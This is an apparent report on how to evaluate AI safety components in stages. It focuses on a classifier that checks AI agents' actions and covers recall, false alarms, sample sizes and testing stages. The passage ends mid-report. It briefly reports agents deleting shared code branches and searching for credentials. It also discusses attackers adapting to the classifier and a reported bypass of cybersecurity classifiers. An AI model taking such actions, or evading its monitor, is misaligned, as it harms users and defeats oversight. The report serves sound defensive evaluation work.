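# Evaluating AI safety components in stages when only some of their properties can be tested in deployment

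## What staged evaluation is and why one test is not enough

Staged evaluation means testing a product in a planned series of steps, with different conditions at each step, because no single test can show everything people need to know about it. Drug regulators, armed forces and software companies do some version of this. The approach suits AI safety components, the parts of a system meant to prevent harm, because everyday use quickly shows whether a component runs properly but seldom shows whether it stops the rare event it was built to stop.

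One example of a safety component is a program that checks the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one, but they tired of the prompts and stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing these approvals with a classifier, in this case a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow or block the action before it runs. Ordinary incidents motivated the design. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete copies on the shared server. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Since August 14,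 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started with this classifier switched on unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Suppose a company installs a classifier of this kind and runs it for a month. The service never goes down, the bill is small, the developers do not complain, and nobody reports any serious damage. The company now knows that the classifier works with its tools and that its staff accept it. It still knows very little about whether the classifier stops dangerous actions. A program that approved every action would have produced the same results if the agents attempted nothing dangerous that month, or if they did and nobody has noticed the damage yet.

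### Component, operational properties, effectiveness

In this report, a component is a part of a larger system that has its own inputs and outputs and is meant to prevent or detect harm. Examples include the action classifier, a filter for requests to misuse a chatbot, an alert that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, and the logic that brakes a car before a collision. A component's operational properties are its integration with the rest of the system, reliability, speed, cost and burden on users. Its effectiveness is how well it prevents the harm it was built to prevent.

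Military testers make nearly the same distinction between "suitability" and "effectiveness", and a weapon needs both. The official American definition of suitability, which the National Academies reproduce, includes availability, compatibility, reliability, maintainability and human factors. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), written for the US Navy's testers, describes a system that always hits its target when fired but is rarely available to fire, and so does not accomplish its mission.

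*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a similar case in medicine. An AI model detected diabetic eye disease in recorded images as accurately as specialists, but it failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. The system would have passed a test of accuracy alone, just as a classifier that blocks nothing would pass if judged only on the quiet month.

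### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no detector

A component that either flags a case or lets it through can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table gives invented numbers for a month in which 100,000 actions reach the classifier.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | All actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

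Two of the usual measures, recall and the false positive rate, are each calculated from a single column. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier catches, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, also commonly called the false-negative rate, which is the term Anthropic uses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier wrongly flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

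The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. The flag rate is the share of all actions that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 1,079 out of 100,000, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are truly dangerous, 80 out of 1,079, or about 7.4%. These quantities depend on one another:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

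precision = recall × base rate ÷ flag rate

The detector's precision is low, even though it errs on only 1% of harmless cases, because of the base rate. There are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so the detector raises more than twelve false alarms for each dangerous action it catches. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, make the same point about screening for rare diseases, where false referrals can far outnumber true detections.

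The company can fill in only part of this table from live operation. It can count its flags and investigate them to separate the 80 dangerous actions from the 999 false alarms, but it does not know how many of the 98,921 unflagged actions were dangerous. If investigators review a month's flags and find 20 dangerous actions and roughly 1,000 false alarms, those figures are equally consistent with a good classifier that missed 5 of 25 dangerous actions and a poor one that missed 80 of 100.

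Many classifiers produce a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Anthropic softened this trade-off by using two steps. A fast filter is instructed to lean toward blocking, and then a slower check, with written reasoning, reviews only the actions that the filter flagged.

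The table also leaves out dangerous actions that never reach the classifier. Claude Code, for example, lets an agent read files, and edit them inside the project folder, without a check. Coverage is the share of dangerous cases that reach the component. If the agents in the example had attempted 125 dangerous actions and 25 had bypassed the classifier, coverage would be 80%. With a recall of 80%, the classifier would stop 80 of the 100 actions that reached it, so the company would be stopping 64% of all 125.

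### How other fields came to divide their tests

Satisfied users are poor evidence that a treatment works. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, describes Banbar, a supposed diabetes cure made of ingredients such as milk sugar and horsetail. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized it in the mid-1930s, the seller produced letters of thanks from customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won the case because the law then required proof that he intended to defraud.

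In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law did not require proof that the drug worked. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies would submit as science a report from a doctor who had tried some samples and found that "eight patients" had all "got along fine." Congress did not require substantial evidence of efficacy from "adequate and well-controlled" studies until 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe. A control group shows what would have happened without the drug, which a report on eight treated patients cannot do.

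Regulations in 1963 then defined the phases of drug testing. Under the current rule, *Phases of an investigation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, researchers in Phase 1 give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they run controlled studies with at most several hundred patients to see whether the drug works against a particular condition. In Phase 3, they test it in several hundred to several thousand people and weigh its overall benefit against its risk. This order means that few people take the drug while doctors know least about it.

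A drug can pass a controlled trial and still do little good in ordinary practice. In 1967 Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished "explanatory" trials, which establish whether a treatment has an effect under controlled conditions, from "pragmatic" trials, which compare treatments as doctors would use them. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* repeats their example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a tumor more sensitive to radiotherapy. In the explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days before radiotherapy, which isolates the drug's effect. In the pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they would in ordinary practice, so the trial tests whether the drug's benefit outweighs the delay. Pragmatic trials need many patients, according to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, because the variation in ordinary practice dilutes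 the effect.

Medical writers usually use "efficacy" for results under ideal conditions and "effectiveness" for results in practice. *Tempering implementation optimism* phrases the two questions as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice* notes, however, that the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane disliked the word "efficacy" and wrote "effectiveness" instead. For a safety component, "effectiveness" covers both settings, so anyone who reports a figure for it has to say which setting it came from.

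American weapons testing had problems with both independence and realism. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) distinguishes developmental testing, which includes component tests, simulation and engineering trials, from operational testing, which tests the complete system in realistic conditions. In the late 1960s, the organizations that ran operational tests often reported to those developing the weapons. Program managers were promoted for getting a system to its next milestone, so they had a reason to withhold bad results. In 1971, Congress required the Department of Defense to report operational test results, and the department told the services to assign the testing to field commands independent of the developers. In 1983, Congress added a director of operational testing, who must state whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm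 that the system is effective and suitable. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing to cover any weapon or "key component" of one.

Realistic conditions proved necessary even for testing operational properties. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that developmental tests tend to overstate reliability because they use highly trained operators, follow a script that the operators often know, leave out enemy countermeasures and replace some functions with simulation. But a field test may still fail to test effectiveness. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), testimony from Congress's auditors, reported a shortage of aerial targets and of devices to simulate enemy electronic warfare, and concluded that the military was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of what they could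 do. An exercise without a credible enemy is like the classifier's quiet month. For AI, the Department of Defense now has separate guidance on developmental testing, in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and on operational testing, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). In this military usage, an operational test examines effectiveness as well as suitability, so the term is broader than "a test of operational properties".

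Software developers release new versions in stages to see how they handle real inputs before they can hurt many users. In shadow mode, the new version runs on live inputs, but its output affects nothing. In a canary release, it handles a small part of the traffic, and the developers can withdraw it quickly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends both for AI agents. It places them after replays of known failures, simulation and attacks in an isolated environment, and before continuous monitoring.

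Medical AI has borrowed from these traditions for decades. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) cites an eight-stage scheme from 1975 for software that advises doctors. Its own version has four stages, from checking that AI is the right solution to the clinical problem through to monitoring after release. People can still misread the stages, however. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, criticizes writers for citing studies of very different designs together, as though they all supported the same claims about use in clinics.

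### The sequence of stages

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for using a test to predict behavior in deployment. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, the test inputs must resemble those in deployment, and success must extend beyond the examples in the test. Live operation best meets the second condition because its inputs are real, but it may contain too few dangerous cases to measure anything. Laboratory testers can generate thousands of dangerous cases, but these may not resemble real ones, and developers may have tuned the component to that kind of example. Evaluators therefore need several tests with different weaknesses.

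Each move toward real use also brings new risks. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends that evaluators state, at every hand-off between stages, which new assumption they are about to test and which controls they have added to limit the consequences. The stages can overlap, as drug phases do, and some work, such as the search for misses, continues for as long as the component is in use. For a safety component the sequence runs as follows:

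1. Listing the claims and sizing the tests: what must the component do, where can anyone observe whether it does it, and how many cases would be enough?
2. Testing effectiveness outside deployment: when testers present dangerous cases, including ones from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the component fail), how many does it catch?
3. Replaying recorded use: what would the component have flagged in activity that has already taken place?
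4. Running silently in shadow mode: does it keep up with live inputs, and how often does it flag them?
5. Acting on a limited scale: what changes once its decisions take effect and people or agents respond to them?
6. Measuring misses: how many dangerous cases get past it in use, judging by samples of unflagged cases and by seeded test cases, which are artificial dangers that evaluators place in live operation?
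7. Comparing outcomes: does less harm occur with the component than without it?
8. Combining the results: is the evidence good enough to extend the component's use, or should its owners change it, restrict it or withdraw it?

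## Deciding what must be shown, where, and with how much testing

Nobody can test the claim that "the component is safe" as it stands. No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, so a useful claim has to spell out what it covers. For a classifier that checks the actions of AI agents, the claim should name the kind of harm, the classifier's version and threshold, and the figure it has to reach. A company might write down these claims before installing one:

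- Every action that can delete, send or publish anything reaches the classifier.
- The classifier answers within half a second at the busiest hour, and if it breaks down, the agents wait.
- It flags no more than 0.5% of harmless actions.
- It catches at least 99% of dangerous actions of the kinds on an agreed list.
- It still catches most of them when someone is trying to get past it.
- When it blocks an action, users and agents do not simply reach the same result by another route.
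- The company suffers less damage with the classifier than without it.

The company should decide in advance which of the claims must hold for a release to go ahead. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes one way to do this. GitHub scans the code it hosts for passwords and keys left there by mistake, and its engineers wanted a language model to weed out the false alarms. Their goal was to reduce false alarms within practical limits on speed, cost and reliability. They treated recall as a safety constraint, so a new version could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a range they had set beforehand. On recorded data, the system they chose removed 95% of the false alarms while meeting that constraint. GitHub took this result as grounds for a live experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

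Each claim also needs to be tested at a stage that can provide evidence for it. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) presents a system that checks the database queries an AI writes for security analysts. The paper accepts tests of the software package as evidence that the design is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation. For stronger claims, it calls for replays of historical data, exercises in which attackers and defenders work together, a period in shadow mode, and limited production use.

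### Five obstacles to measuring effectiveness in use

Installing the component and observing it works well for measuring speed or cost. Measuring effectiveness the same way, by counting what the component catches and misses, would be simplest, but it presents five difficulties, and a component may face all five at once.

Dangerous cases are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 20 of those actions are dangerous. Reviewers who picked actions at random would have to read an average of 50,000 to find one dangerous action.

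Misses also go unnoticed among the unflagged actions, and the damage may surface months later or never. Auditing unflagged actions recovers some of the missing information but takes considerable labor. GitHub found that developers close alerts for many reasons, such as having replaced the exposed password, accepting the risk, or wanting to clear an obstacle to their work. Counting every closed alert as a false alarm would therefore give the wrong error rates.

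When a safety component intervenes, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned maneuver or steps in. If it allows the maneuver, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Investigators then have to use data recorded before the braking to simulate the maneuver and how other drivers might have reacted, so their answer depends on the simulation. For action classifiers, the difficulty depends on the blocked action. A reviewer can often tell from the text of a command that it would have deleted a database, but may not be able to tell whether an email would have leaked anything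 important.

Attackers may be absent during the test, or may adapt to the component afterwards. They can study what a classifier blocks and change their methods, so a recall figure from last month's attacks may be too high for next month's. They can also make repeated attempts. If a classifier misses 20% of attempts, independently of one another, an attacker has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting through at least once in three attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore studies bounds on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous task within a whole budget of attempts.

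Finally, exposing people to the danger may be unacceptable. The cleanest live measurement of recall would let all 20 dangerous actions run each day and record which ones the classifier would have stopped. Few companies could justify that if the actions destroy customers' data. Safeguards reduce the danger, but they bring back the problem that intervening hides what would have happened. Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that developers of self-driving cars almost always test them with trained operators ready to take over. When an operator takes over, the developers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done.

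These obstacles affect some properties much more than others, so each property has a stage that suits it best.

| Property | Best stage for measuring it | What other stages add |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, speed, reliability and cost | Shadow mode | Tests outside deployment find gross faults early; limited action shows what happens when agents must wait for an answer |
| Flag rate | Replay and shadow mode | Prepared test sets cannot supply it, because testers choose the mix of cases |
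| False positive rate | Replay and shadow mode, with a review of flags | Limited action brings complaints about wrongly blocked work |
| Recall on known kinds of danger | Tests outside deployment | Seeded test cases check the figure again in live conditions |
| Recall on the dangers that occur in use | Measuring misses | Replay gives an early estimate if the records contain known incidents |
| Coverage | Measuring misses | A study of the design identifies routes around the component |
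| Resistance to attackers who adapt | Red-teaming outside deployment | Live incidents reveal new methods of attack |
| Burden on users, and their reactions | Limited action | Shadow mode predicts the number of interruptions but not how people respond |
| Reduction in harm | Comparing outcomes | Earlier stages supply reasons to expect a reduction |

### What the flag rate reveals

The flag rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also easy to overinterpret. Suppose the company with 1,000,000 actions a day is choosing between two classifiers. Both wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless actions, but one catches 80% of the dangerous actions and the other catches 20%.

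| Per day | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions caught | 16 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All flags | 4,016 | 4,004 |
| Precision | 0.40% | 0.10% |

The poor classifier lets through four times as many dangerous actions, yet the daily totals differ by only 12 flags, which is less than they vary by chance. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(1,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 63, more than five times the difference between the classifiers.

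Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because the company would need to know the false positive rate almost exactly. The difference grows in proportion to time, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of time, so the difference would reach two standard deviations after about 110 days. But if the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 0.4012%, perhaps because the developers had started a new kind of project, that would add the same 12 flags a day.

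The flag-rate formula given earlier explains these results. It adds the flags on dangerous actions to the flags on harmless ones, each as a share of all actions:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In the example, the base rate is 0.002%, so even perfect recall would contribute at most 0.002 percentage points to a flag rate of about 0.4%. Rearranging the formula shows how far apart the flag rate and the false positive rate are:

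flag rate − false positive rate = base rate × (recall − false positive rate)

The flag rate and the false positive rate can never differ by more than the base rate. The flag rate can therefore stand in for the false positive rate when the base rate is much smaller than the false positive rate. That is the case here, where the flag rate is 0.4016% and the false positive rate is 0.4%. The substitution fails when the alarm threshold is very high. If the company raised the threshold until only 0.001% of harmless actions set off an alarm, and recall somehow stayed at 80%, there would be about 10 false alarms and 16 true ones each day. The flag rate would then be 0.0026%, which is 2.6 times the false positive rate.

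The company does not know its base rate in advance, but it can review a few hundred flags. If nearly all of them are false alarms, and the company has good reason to think dangerous actions are a small share of all actions, then the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. Reviewing every flag would also show whether the classifier catches 16 dangerous actions a day or 4, but not how many the classifier misses.

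So the company can estimate the false positive rate to within about 0.012 percentage points from one day of silent running, but may not get a usable estimate of recall even after months. To measure recall, it needs a set of cases it already knows to be dangerous.

### How many dangerous cases are enough

If testers present 20 dangerous actions and the classifier catches 16, its measured recall is 80%. Its true recall, the share it would catch over an endless supply of similar cases, could be well above or below 80%. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives a range for the true recall. A classifier with recall at the lower end of the 95% interval would catch 16 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and one with recall at the upper end would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 56% to 94% for 16 out of 20, from 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and from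 about 77% to 82% for 800 out of 1,000.

A test on only 20 known dangerous cases can separate the two classifiers in the example, which months of flag counts could not do. A classifier that caught 4 out of 20 would have an interval from 6% to 44%, which does not overlap with the interval for 16 out of 20.

The arithmetic is simpler when the test finds no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a recall of at least 99%, testers need to bring the bound down to 1%, which takes 300 cases by the rule and 299 by the exact formula. If the recall were below 99%, testers would see 299 catches without a miss less than 5%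 of the time.

| Recall to support with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The figures in the table are minimums, and a planner who adopts them will often reject a good component. A classifier whose true recall is 99.5%, well above the target, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a miss. The company should therefore decide before the test how many misses it will accept, and plan for more cases. If it fixes the classifier after each miss and reruns the same cases until all pass, the final run proves very little, because the fixes may work only for those cases.

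*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same calculation to published sets of harmful requests for language models, such as StrongREJECT and AdvBench. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, a test with StrongREJECT's 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 59%. A clean result is still of some use as an upper bound, since no harmful answers to 520 prompts supports a rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

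The best way to set the recall target is to work backwards from the harm the company can tolerate. Twenty dangerous actions a day add up to 7,300 a year. A recall of 80% lets through 1,460 of them, and 99% lets through 73. If the company could tolerate only one a year, it would need a recall of about 99.986%, and to support that figure its testers would need to run nearly 22,000 dangerous cases without a miss. It would probably do better to reduce the number of dangerous actions that agents attempt, or add a second safeguard, than to try to prove that one classifier is that reliable.

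It could instead collect the cases from live use. At 20 a day, 299 dangerous actions would occur in 15 days, but reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 15 million actions to find that many. If the classifier's true recall were 80%, it would also let about 60 of the 299 through during those 15 days.

### Why repeated runs do not count as separate cases

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict another. Test sets often break this assumption. Suppose a tester writes one scenario in which an agent tries to delete a customer database, and runs it 299 times. If the classifier catches the agent every time, the tester has learned that the classifier reliably catches that scenario. The classifier may still miss an agent that leaks the database, and more runs of the first scenario would not reveal this.

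*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of its 225 scenarios 30 times per model, for 6,750 runs per model. The answers hardly varied between runs because the designers had turned off the models' randomness. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, about 5.5 times too small, so the designers analyzed the results by scenario.

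In less extreme cases, cases from the same group are similar without being identical. A common correction estimates how many independent cases the data are worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of cases, m is the average number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.6, are equivalent to only about 48 independent segments. If a red team produces its 299 dangerous cases by writing 23 scenarios and wording each one 13 ways, and the correlation is 0.5, the cases are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. A clean result then supports a recall of roughly 93% instead of 99%.

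The correlation is seldom known precisely, and it can't be estimated from results with no misses. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends using the number of independent groups as the main guide to sample size. If the results vary, testers can calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions. This calculation treats each group as a single observation when its results are perfectly correlated and makes no adjustment when they are uncorrelated.

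Readers cannot always make these corrections from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined rates at or near zero that AI developers had reported. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while in Google's report on Gemini the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the difficulty. Readers cannot apply the rule of three directly to any of these counts. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials or the rounding, readers cannot tell whether any events occurred.

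Live operation has clusters too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several causes. A car may enter weather that makes repeated mistakes likely, or a first error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. An agent that spends an afternoon on one project likewise produces thousands of similar actions. A million actions a day may therefore provide far fewer than a million independent tests, even for the false positive rate.

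### How far operation alone can go

For some systems the tolerable failure rate is so low that no realistic period of use could demonstrate it. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for self-driving cars is the best-known example. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive n miles without a death, where

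n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

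The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, so it is a lower limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. A larger fleet could drive those miles in less time, but the total would be the same.

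Common events require far fewer test miles by the same method. Showing that the cars injure no more people than human drivers do would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months for the same fleet. Doing the same for police-reported or otherwise recorded crashes, which occur 190 times per 100 million miles, would take 1.6 million miles. Road testing can therefore support some safety claims well before it can support a claim about deaths. The claim that a low crash rate implies a low death rate needs separate evidence.

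Aviation engineers had met the problem much earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Requiring such high reliability is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

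Butler and Finelli allow one exception that matters for AI components. If a system receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly, testers can compress years of operation into a short test. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days to reach the same standard. Red-teamers do this when they give a classifier thousands of dangerous actions in an afternoon. But someone has to decide whether each answer was correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the test.

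Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not shorten testing, because showing that redundant programs fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system. If three programs vote on each decision and each fails once in a million executions, at least two should fail together only about three times in a trillion, provided that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine a pair of programs that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would predict. Testers could run the pair for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have. Two classifiers with similar training could easily fail on the same inputs too.

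Littlewood and Strigini approach the limit through prediction. They ask how long a program will continue to work if it has run for a time t₀ without failure and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will last for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before there was an even chance of another billion.

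### Whether prior evidence can reduce the testing

The main reply to these calculations is that evaluators usually know something about a system before it operates, including how engineers designed it, how it did in simulation, and perhaps how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the results of operation. The evaluator states how probable different failure rates seem beforehand and updates those probabilities as the results come in. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, "95% confidence" means that an unsafe car would have passed the test at most 5% of the time, whereas in the Bayesian calculation it means that the evaluator now assigns a 95% probability to the car being safe enough.

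Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried this reply on the RAND example. They assumed a company that wants its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers and is already 90% confident that they are. Many possibilities fit that belief, so they used the least favorable one, in which there is a 90% probability that the cars only just meet the goal and a 10% probability that they are very slightly worse than human drivers, which makes the problem as hard as possible to detect.

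Expressed as odds, 90% confidence is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. A company that starts at 90% and wants to reach 95% therefore needs a road test that multiplies its odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A company that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A company that starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

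Prior evidence can matter in either direction, so the argument depends on whether anyone can justify a starting confidence of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because they do not use machine learning. That argument does not apply to a classifier that is itself a large language model. A good record with earlier products is also weaker support than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes out of eight. Someone would also have to show that all eight products met the same demanding target and that the new product is similar enough to them.

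A single failure can also erase the advantage. Zhao and colleagues find that, after one death, the company with 90% starting confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The cautious method requires more miles because the failure counts heavily against the belief that had reduced the company's required mileage.

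Updates also weaken prior evidence, a serious problem for AI components because developers change models and prompts so often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that high prior confidence could make road testing feasible, but requires testing the same software version that the reliability claim covers. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a company carries evidence over from one version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more, far above the old version's 69 million.

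Doubts about independence can make further successes reduce confidence in a system. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, the evaluator suspects that successive decisions are related. Confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This is because a very long run of successes starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions, which an unreliable system could also have survived. Salako and Zhao conclude that operational testing is futile unless the evaluator has enough confidence in the system beforehand.

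Evaluators should record a monitor's misses and false alarms separately from the beginning, even if the headline figure combines them. Salako and Muhammad compare evaluators who know only that a monitor made an error with evaluators who also know which type it was. After one error, the less informed evaluators can conclude that a moderate amount of further success will restore their confidence. Those who know the type may need a thousand times as much, or no amount may be enough, depending on what they can assume about how rare each type of error could be.

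For the company with 20 dangerous actions a day, the same method shows that starting confidence changes the number of test cases needed by only a few hundred. If the company is 90% confident that the classifier misses no more than 0.1% of dangerous actions, it needs 83 cases without a miss, instead of 299, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%. If its starting confidence is 10%, it needs 569. Testers can easily produce a few hundred more cases, so the company would usually do better to write them than to argue over its starting confidence. Prior evidence helps most where each trial is expensive or dangerous, as on public roads. Even there, the calculation depends on somebody noticing every failure, which is more likely with road deaths than with a classifier's misses.

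## Testing effectiveness outside deployment

If a classifier catches all 299 dangerous cases in a test, its recall is probably at least 99% on cases like those, but it may be much lower on other kinds of danger. Testers therefore need to know what population their cases represent, as well as how many they have. Test cases come from four main sources.

| Source of cases | Population it represents | How it can mislead |
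|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and wrote down | Quiet failures and new methods are missing |
| Synthetic cases | Dangers that the writers, or the model writing for them, thought of | The cases may resemble the training data more than real use |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that particular testers tried, with limited time, access and pay | Other attackers may be more skilled or persistent |
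| Simulation | Situations that a model of the environment can generate | Anything the model lacks is missing, and people may not react as it assumes |

### Recorded incidents

Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only the harm that people noticed. Suppose the company with the action classifier has records of 40 past incidents. In 30 of them an agent deleted something important, and in 10 it leaked data. The classifier catches 90% of deletions and 30% of leaks, so it catches 30 of the 40 incidents, or 75%. But people are more likely to notice a missing database than a leak. If the agents actually caused 30 deletions and 70 leaks, the classifier would catch only 48% of them.

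An incident also becomes a weaker test once developers have used it to improve the component. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work, and within days outside researchers reported a way around them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This result is good evidence that the fix worked, but a poor estimate of recall on the next technique, because Anthropic built the new classifier to block this one. The fix also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

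### Synthetic cases

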